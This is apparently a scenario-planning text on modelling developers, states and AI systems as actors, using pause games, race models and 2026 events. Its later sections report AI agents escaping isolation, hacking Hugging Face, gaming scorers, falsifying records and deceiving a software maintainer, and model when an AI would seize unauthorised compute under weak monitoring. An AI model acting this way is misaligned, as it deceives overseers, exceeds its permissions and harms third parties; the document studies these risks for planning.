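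Governments are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The team can account for this delay in a storyline by dating each stage of a law. If a legislature takes two years to pass and enforce a rule, and developers train a new generation of models every six months, they will make about four decisions before the rule affects them.

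### When a company or a state counts as one actor

Game theory treats each player as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison questioned this in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. He explained the crisis first as the choices of unified governments, then as the output of organisations following their routines, and finally as the result of bargaining between officials with different aims. Each explanation included factors the others left out.

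A scenario team loses little by treating an organisation as one actor if no group inside it both wants a different outcome and could block or reverse the decision before the next event in the storyline. Allison's accounts do not include a practical test like this for when the simplification is adequate.

Anthropic passes this test for its six-week delay because Amodei announced it and no shareholder or employee is known to have tried to stop it. Employees need their own entry for a longer conflict over the pace of AI. A total of 1,171 employees at several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The heads of leading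 developers called for a slowdown two months later. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that this consensus followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation with a dire warning. Employees have power because they can leave for a rival, but the order of events does not prove that they changed their employers' minds.

A team can treat the US government as one actor for some decisions but not others. A president can set up a hotline or sign a voluntary accord without Congress, but needs the Senate to ratify a treaty. Individual states can also pass their own AI laws unless Congress prevents them. In the institute's storyline, the team can model the United States as one actor when two governments open talks in 2028, then split it into president and Senate when the treaty comes up for ratification.

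### A game between two developers

Most of a developer's options depend on what its rivals do. Suppose developers A and B each have to decide whether to pause or continue training more capable models. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. All the numbers are invented.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **A continues** | 7 | 4 |

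Developer A prefers a joint pause, since both developers get time for safety work and neither falls behind. Pausing alone is A's worst outcome, because B takes the lead and may build something dangerous anyway. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both developers pause and one where neither does, as in the shipping companies' choice between green and dirty disposal.

If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, A's expected payoffs are

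- pausing: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
- continuing: 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*

Pausing is a best response only if 10*p* is at least 4 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other developer pauses, so *p* must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Two developers who both prefer a joint pause will therefore continue if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause.

The result depends heavily on the reward for continuing while the other pauses, which is 7 here. If that reward is *T*, the threshold is 4 / (14 − *T*) for values of *T* up to 10. It rises to 80% when *T* is 9 and to 100% when *T* is 10. Above 10, A does better by continuing whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both continue and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, trusting the other to pause doesn't change either actor's best choice.

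Much of the disagreement about AI races is over the size of *T*. Someone who agrees with Trump that there will be a winner and a loser would put it far above 10. It would be much lower for someone who expects that a developer racing ahead might lose control of its own system, because the disaster would harm the winner too. A team should write down which view each actor holds, since two actors in the same game can disagree about the payoffs.

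Repetition can make cooperation possible even when *T* is above 10. Suppose that the developers face the same choice repeatedly, and that if one cheats, both abandon the pause for good. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, honouring the pause is worthwhile when δ is at least (*T* − 10) / (*T* − 4). This threshold is 0.25 when *T* is 12 and about 0.83 when *T* is 40. But one developer might gain a lead so large that no rival could punish it afterwards. That possibility raises *T*, and it lowers δ because there may be no next round.

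### What makes a pause easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety. One is trust that others will cooperate, which is *p* in this game. The other four correspond to its four payoffs. The next table changes each payoff by two points and leaves the rest alone:

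| Change | Lowest *p* at which A pauses | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | – |
| Both pause: 10 to 12 | 44% | Researchers learn to make good use of the extra time. |
| A pauses alone: 0 to 2 | 40% | A has a long lead, or its caution attracts staff and customers. |
| A continues alone: 7 to 5 | 44% | A regulator holds back models trained during the pause. |
| Both continue: 4 to 2 | 40% | An accident convinces A that racing is more dangerous than it thought. |

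More developers make a pause harder. Suppose A has three rivals that decide independently, and a single one continuing is enough to leave A with the payoff of 0 or 4. The probability that all three pause then has to reach 57%, so each must be about 83% likely to pause. This may be too pessimistic, because a weak developer that continues would not threaten the leaders much. The team should count only rivals that could overtake the others during the pause.

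Seeing what the others do helps a great deal. If B can check, before deciding, that A has really paused, B will pause too, because pausing then gives it 10 and continuing gives it 7. A can predict this and pause first. This works only while *T* is below 10 and B can tell a real pause from a staged one, so inspection matters more than promises in this game.

The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 why promises are weak in games of this kind. A developer that secretly plans to continue gets 7 if its rival pauses and 4 if the rival continues, so it has a reason to promise a pause. An honest developer would make the same promise, so the rival learns little from it.

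A law can change the payoffs directly. If *T* is 12, continuing is always better without a penalty. A 3-point penalty for continuing reduces its payoff to 9 against a rival that pauses and 1 against a rival that continues. A joint pause is then an equilibrium again, and each developer prefers to pause if *p* is at least 50%. With a penalty above 4 points, pausing is better whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

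### How close the race is

The two-choice game does not account for how far ahead each actor is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*. The fastest team wins, and its system is safe with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

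Suppose that there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which is also the most it could expect to get by winning. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to stay behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The size of the lead therefore limits how careful the leader can be. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. Once the lead is as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

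Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. To their surprise, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Teams that know they are almost level have to cut safety nearly to zero, but uncertainty about how close the race is makes them more careful on average.

Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, to help developers agree on a common measure of capability. Regulators need some such measure to set limits, but in the model, publishing this progress would make a close race more dangerous. Information about rivals' safety work could make the race safer, but the model does not cover this because no team in it can observe or promise a level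 of safety before the others choose.

Assuming a single race with a single winner is also a strong assumption. Several companies now sell advanced AI models, and so far none has won decisively. The race model is most useful for a storyline in which one developer believes the next system will settle the contest.

### Testing the game against 2026

Anthropic's scaling policy once committed the company to act alone. The original version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. In the current version, from July, it blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers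 would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This outcome corresponds to the payoff of 0 for pausing alone.

Anthropic kept a set of commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company that believed *T* was above 10 would have no reason to promise this, except for show. The policy therefore appears to fit the game with two equilibria, with "confident" corresponding to the 57%, although Anthropic gives no number.

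Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) also reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits both models. A developer far enough ahead can stop for a while without losing much, so pausing alone is worth more than 0. If it is worth more than 4, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The policy also implies that a scare in a close race could lead to no pause, since every developer could truthfully say that it lacked a significant lead.

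Critics of the change can say that Anthropic removed a promise just as keeping it was about to become a burden. Defenders reply that the old promise had bad effects. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports the argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had made a binding commitment. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A promise that its maker can cancel should therefore raise a scenario team's *p* only a little.

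On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported independent evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. Aumann's argument implies that the endorsements alone are weak evidence of what the companies would do. The evaluators could provide stronger evidence because they can see what a company is training. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

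By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. But according to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, the evaluators give each company less confidence in the other than the pledges suggest. This problem will probably last, because an evaluator who has seen enough to reassure a rival has probably also seen things the company wouldn't want the rival to know.

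Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI independently paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said that the pause weakened its competitive position. The pause shows that a developer can stop some work without waiting for its rivals, but a scenario team can't infer from it how much OpenAI trusted those rivals, because the model's misbehaviour had made continuing more dangerous and less attractive even if everyone else went on.

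Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company also began, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that in the same essay Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Waiting 14 days alone while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone is about what one would expect from a developer that thinks a long pause is worthwhile only if its rivals pause too.

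A company may also have less flattering reasons for a delay. It may choose one so short that it loses almost nothing and still be praised for it, or it may have needed the time for other reasons. Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If a rival announced a delay of its own and Anthropic then extended its pause, the game with two equilibria would become a more plausible explanation. Business Standard's account of OpenAI's statement on the same day mentions the September pause and a call for common standards, but no matching delay.

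The payoff of 10 for a joint pause also needs a narrower definition of "pause". Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and by "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe while training continues. He might therefore put a joint slowdown at 10 and a joint halt below 4. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A team modelling Anthropic needs the same answer, because the company would respond differently to a treaty that stops all frontier training than to a rule that delays each model by three months.

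### What the White House accord changes

The September 2026 accord could have raised developers' confidence in one another. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump. According to IANS, they promised four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

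The accord does not limit the pace of AI development, so it does not change what a company gains by continuing while a rival pauses. It could still increase trust if each company learned that the others were careful. But the outside auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals cannot see the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so rivals might not be able to compare the reports even if they could see them.

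Two other provisions may matter more in a storyline. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which gives them a place to negotiate something stronger. They also accept that governments may one day turn the steps into law. Amodei already wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. If Congress passed such a law in 2028, a developer that slowed down would no longer be letting its American rivals get ahead. Before then, the companies may have trouble agreeing on limits even if they all want them, because, as Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

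### States that threaten sabotage

No legislature can pass a law that binds both the United States and China, so the easiest remedy is unavailable in the game between them. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, and Amodei welcomed these steps in his second essay. A hotline can keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither can use it to check whether the other is slowing its AI development.

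Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligent AI system could threaten every other state's survival, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop any state that tries to build one first. AI projects are also easy to disrupt. Spies can tamper with training, hackers can attack a data centre's power or cooling, and missiles can destroy the building as a last resort. Each state expects such attacks and so holds back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

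In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers *T*, the payoff from racing ahead while the other state pauses. Suppose this payoff is 12 if the project succeeds and 2 if the other state sabotages it. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 12 − 10*q*, which falls below the 10 from a joint pause once *q* is above 20%. Sabotage can therefore deter racing without being certain to succeed, if the prize for racing is only slightly better than a joint pause. If the prize were worth 50, sabotage would have to succeed more than 83% of the time.

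The threat also has to be credible. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would risk a war, so it would carry out the threat only if it thought that letting the rival finish was even worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that the rival's success would threaten the government's survival, which would make the threat credible. But a government that believes this also has a strong reason to evade such threats itself by racing in secret.

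Other critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a government may misjudge how close its rival is to superintelligence, and so attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that deterrence requires a clear line, and that states must be able to see a rival approaching it in time to respond. Unlike a missile launch, a new training method may leave no trace outside the building where it is developed. Defenders can reply that being fairly likely to be caught may be enough to deter a government, which helps with the risk of missing a dangerous project but not with the risk of attacking a harmless one.

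The argument also assumes that governments control their developers. If a private company starts a forbidden training run, its government may learn of the run after the rival government does, and must then decide whether to stop the company or defend it. A storyline that relies on MAIM should specify who ordered the training run, who detected it, and how long the rival had to act.

In the institute's 2029 talks, inspecting the other side's data centres would give a government better grounds for trusting a pause, but also a better list of targets if the pause failed. Either delegation might accept inspections to build trust or refuse them to avoid revealing targets, so the players in a role-play should have instructions on both.

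## AI systems as actors

In the storyline of fast progress and weak coordination, a leading developer hands most of its engineering to its own AI systems in 2028. Until then, people and organisations make every decision in the story. For the period after that, the team has to decide how to write the systems themselves into the plot.

The institute can treat AI as a driving force. "Speed of capability progress" is then a variable, like the price of chips, and the actions of any particular system don't matter. This is enough if the institute only wants to know how much electricity data centres will use or how many testers to hire.

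The team can also treat an AI system as a tool that adds to another actor's power. If AI tools help a government search satellite images for secret data centres, the team might raise that government's power to detect cheating from 3 to 6. The government's aims stay the same, and the tools do not get their own row in the scoring table.

The team can also treat the system as an actor and give it objectives, strategies and power ratings, as it would a ministry or a shipping company. One storyline may need all three treatments. For example, the developer's systems could be a driving force in the job market, an instrument the army uses, and an actor inside the data centre where they do the engineering.

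### A test for being an actor

An AI system is a candidate for modeling as an actor if it pursues a goal over time, chooses between means, and adjusts to what others do. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has only one means of reaching its goal. A chess program meets all three conditions, but only within a game, so it can't change a storyline about AI policy.

The test is about behaviour, so an AI system does not have to be conscious to pass it. Companies such as GlobeTrade also pass it, although people don't think of companies as having feelings.

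A system that passes the test may not need its own row. If it always does what its operator would have chosen, the team can predict its actions from the operator's aims, and it is simpler to treat the system as an instrument. A separate row is worth adding only if the system might do something its operator would not have wanted, and if this would change what happens next.

### The incidents of July 2026

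There was less behaviour to test in this way in 2025. In June 2025, Prospect quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought that AI systems had told "a blatant lie" that neither their instructions nor their intended training called for. But a false answer in a single reply shows little about whether a system pursues a goal over time.

Two incidents in July 2026 provide better evidence. In the first, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through many steps) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

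Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

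The agents clearly pursued a goal. Most of those on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They soon got the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they spent days trying to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the effort gained them nothing. A team writing a similar event therefore has to specify what the system believes about its situation as well as its goal.

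The agents also chose between methods. One agent that had become a coordinator considered replacing the software under attack, falsifying records of agents' actions, and tampering with the scoring, and it assigned other agents to all three. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others.

The agents also adjusted to one another. They agreed on messages for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When one agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

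The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most came from one agent's effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the agent's behaviour its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive conduct towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

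These agents pass the test for events that last hours or days. They also did things their operators did not want, so a team that had modeled them as instruments of OpenAI or AISI would not have predicted those actions.

### Whether the aims last

A storyline that runs to 2035 also needs something to carry an agent's aim forward after its run ends. In July 2026, notes did this to a limited extent. The agent that started the main message board prepared a file on its research into cheating and gave it to the agent that became the coordinator. In AISI's runs, later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. In both incidents, however, the successors had the same kind of task as their predecessors, so they had their own reason to continue.

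Training can also give every new copy of a model the same tendency. OpenAI cleared an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system in the first days of July, and by 8 July agents had set up another. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced elaborate cheating.

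But agents can share a recurring tendency without having a lasting aim, just as a thousand drivers may all speed when they are late without sharing a plan. The agents' conduct fits a tendency to cheat and seek help when a task seems impossible, which doesn't require that they wanted freedom or influence beyond the task. Their conduct doesn't rule out such an aim, since access to more systems would have helped them pursue it as well as complete the task.

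Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. According to The Decoder, METR itself had wanted investigators to pursue such questions and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. There were so many records that the three researchers had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have made the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

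AISI staff cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. These instructions cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

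### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to giving an AI system its own row. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it. They consider "intelligence" too slippery a concept for reasoning about the future and divide it into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A very capable system need not have much power, and Narayanan does not expect even self-improving AI systems to be an exception. In remarks published by O'Reilly, he says that ordinary market and regulatory measures can deal with safety without pausing development or banning open-source AI.

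On this view, a scenario team should treat AI as a driving force and an instrument, and look for a human decision behind every event. Many such decisions lay behind the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's staff set impossible tasks, left out safeguards they used for public products, and did not follow up an internal team's observation of the message board in late May. AISI's staff deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off filters against misuse. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's publication, carries the opinion that blaming a rogue agent is inappropriate because humans failed to control the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's later work supports a similar diagnosis. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that gets the right answer by breaking into another company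 is accurate but hardly reliable.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws too strong a conclusion from slow change. By her account, they first claim that AI's effects arrive gradually, then infer that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies, and then that it is normal. She calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". The inference does have a gap, since a technology could take decades to spread and still behave in ways that no earlier tool did.

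A more useful reply for storylines is to separate responsibility from prediction. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites the postman, but predicting whether it will bite requires studying the dog. Similarly, OpenAI was responsible for what happened in July, but knowing its managers' aims would not have led anyone to expect an attack on Hugging Face. A storyline needs to include both the human decisions that gave the agents the opportunity and the agents' pursuit of a passing mark, which explains what they did with it.

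Critics call words such as "aim" and "deceive" anthropomorphic because they attribute human motives to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were not acting maliciously but only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody intended. Neither description requires the system to have aims of its own beyond the task.

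Someone who defends treating AI systems as actors can accept all this. Solving the evaluation problem is a goal, and the scoring method needs only a description of goals that predicts choices. The danger is adding human motives, such as fear of death, without evidence. Assuming that fear would have led to a bad prediction in July, when many agents volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own runs and help only other agents. Some of them thought they had little chance of passing anyway, so the sacrifice may have been small. Their use of the word "altruistic" is weak evidence of kindness, since models learn the word from people.

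### Scoring an actor whose aims nobody knows

An analyst can estimate a shipping company's aims from its accounts and past decisions. For an AI system that does not exist yet, the team should list several hypotheses about its aims, work out which action it would prefer under each, and branch the storyline only where those actions differ.

The hypotheses should come from observed behaviour where possible. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Twenty-five were following another agent's assignment or taking a share of the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail. The agents' written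 reasoning may have been fairly candid, because agents that wanted to falsify records of their actions showed no interest in disguising their thoughts. Still, the counts come from one attack, so they can suggest hypotheses but don't show how common each aim is in general.

Suppose that in 2028 the developer's engineering system receives a task it cannot complete with the computing power it is allowed to use. It can report the fault and stop, or take extra computing power without permission. The team considers two hypotheses:

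- The finisher wants a good mark for its current task. It gives the mark a weight of 0.9 and lasting access to computing power a weight of 0.1.
- The accumulator wants access that it can use later, whatever its task. It gives the mark a weight of 0.3 and lasting access a weight of 0.7.

The developer can choose how to mark a report of a faulty task. Under the old marking, the system gets almost nothing for it. Under the new marking, it gets full marks, which resembles OpenAI's plan to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. All the scores are invented:

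| Action | Mark | Lasting access | Finisher's weighted score | Accumulator's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fault, old marking | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Report the fault, new marking | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Take the computing power and get away with it | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Under the old marking, both the finisher and the accumulator prefer to take the computing power, so the team does not need a branch and cannot infer the system's aims from the theft. Under the new marking, the finisher reports the fault (9.2 against 8.0), but the accumulator still takes the computing power (8.0 against 4.4).

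The exact weights matter less than whether they fall above or below a threshold. If *w* is the weight on lasting access, reporting under the new marking scores 10(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 10 − 8*w*, which exceeds 8 only when *w* is below 0.25.

Monitoring changes the choice again. Let *p* be the probability that the system avoids being caught if it takes the computing power, and suppose it scores 0 on both objectives if it is caught. Taking the computing power then has an expected score of 8*p*. Under the new marking, the accumulator prefers taking it only if 8*p* is above 4.4, so *p* must exceed 55%.

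If the developer adopts both the new marking and monitoring that catches 60% of attempts, *p* is 40%, the expected score of taking the computing power is 3.2, and both kinds of system report the fault. Without the new marking, both would take the computing power despite the same monitoring, because 3.2 is still more than 1.1 or 1.7.

The storyline therefore does not branch in 2028. For three years the system reports every faulty task, and the developer's managers come to believe that it has no interest in acquiring access. In 2031 the government takes control of the developer and, in a hurry, cuts back monitoring until it catches only 20% of attempts. This raises the expected score of taking the computing power to 6.4. The storyline branches at this point, because a finisher keeps reporting faults but an accumulator starts taking what it can.

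The managers had misread the record, because both kinds of system behaved alike under strong monitoring. Asking the system would not have helped much either, because an accumulator has as much reason as a finisher to say it only wants to do its job. Similarly, a developer that plans to keep racing has reason to promise a pause.

The institute could use the example to plan a test to distinguish between the hypotheses. It would give the system a faulty task under the new marking, in a sealed environment where monitoring appeared weak, and see which action the system chose. But a system that recognised the test might behave as it would under close monitoring.

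A team could add a hypothesis that the system adopts goals from whoever addresses it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Under this hypothesis, the storyline has to specify who sends the message, which could be a hostile government.

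### How access and oversight change power

An AI system's power to carry out a strategy can change in an afternoon, when someone connects it to the internet or cancels a password, whereas a shipping company's power changes over years as it buys ships and wins customers. The team should therefore rate an AI system in a particular setting. For example, the same model's power to gain unauthorised access might be rated 1 when it is a closely monitored public product and 7 when it is in an unmonitored test with a route to the internet.

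After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This result belongs with a team's hypotheses about aims rather than power, because instructions affect what a model attempts and may leave its ability to succeed unchanged. It is evidence that a system may give more weight to staying within limits when someone states them.

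Monitoring affects power because it can stop an attempt in progress. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails it uses for public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Both claims are retrospective, and OpenAI's staff had used hindsight from the same incident to improve a monitor, so a team should expect worse performance against new kinds of behaviour.

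An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In the 2031 branch, the team should write down who receives the alert, whether that person may stop the system, and what the government would lose by stopping it. The developer and the government are still actors in these events, and their choices determine much of the system's power.

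### One actor or many

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal model. They shared an aim and divided the work, which is a reason to model them as a single actor. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined.

The agents also interfered with one another. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

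Copies of an AI system, like a company or government, can be treated as one actor for a decision if no dissenter could block or reverse it in time. The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face could not stop the other 700, so the copies can share one row for that decision. They need at least two rows for the decision about e-mailing the dataset's owner, because one agent wanted to ask and another prevented it.

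People inside an organisation can also report a plan to outsiders, as employees of AI developers have done. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A team should not rely on a dissenting copy to expose a plan in its storyline unless the team explains why that copy would report the plan and to whom.

The number of copies matters even when they do not coordinate. If each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies starts one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies of one model in similar situations are unlikely to be independent, which lowers the chance that any of them starts a board but raises the chance that hundreds join once one has. The team can give the first copy its own entry until others find the board, then combine those that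 join into one actor for as long as they act together.

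## How published AI scenarios and exercises handle their actors

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures for civil servants to test policies against. Its team built them from critical uncertainties, much as the AI safety institute built its four scenarios. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, so they had to decide what each company and government would do.

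The most extreme of the five British futures resembles *AI 2027*. In both, the United States and China race to build stronger AI, the leading AI system secretly works against the people who run it, and someone leaks a memo about its behaviour. In *AI 2027* the memo leads to a change in who controls the system, but the British scenario does not identify anyone who responds to its memo.

### Five futures from six uncertainties

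The six uncertainties are how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in it, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how much nations cooperate. Each has a five-point scale between two plausible extremes for 2030, and the extremes alone give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. An earlier set of scenarios, from 2023, had five uncertainties and 32 combinations. The 2023 team compared each outcome with every other and discarded combinations whose outcomes did not fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 team kept broadly the same framework but rewrote every scenario.

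This is more careful than crossing two factors and assuming they are independent. But two outcomes can be compatible even if no one has explained who brings them about. "Global cooperation" is still an axis, although governments decide how much to cooperate.

In Take-Off, the most extreme future, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The foremost system, which picked up hidden goals in training, now controls critical systems because people dismissed safety concerns during the arms race. A leaked memo suggested that it had tried to copy itself to an outside server. Readers never learn who dismissed the concerns. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, so it could have been an executive, a general or the president.

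An official needs this information to work out when Britain could have changed the outcome and whom it would have had to persuade, but not to judge whether hospitals would cope in such a world.

The team tried to leave out any intervention by the UK government so that civil servants could use the scenarios to test policies, but Augmented Growth, the most cooperative scenario, seems to include a UK policy decision. In it, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, so its government has presumably agreed to the standards.

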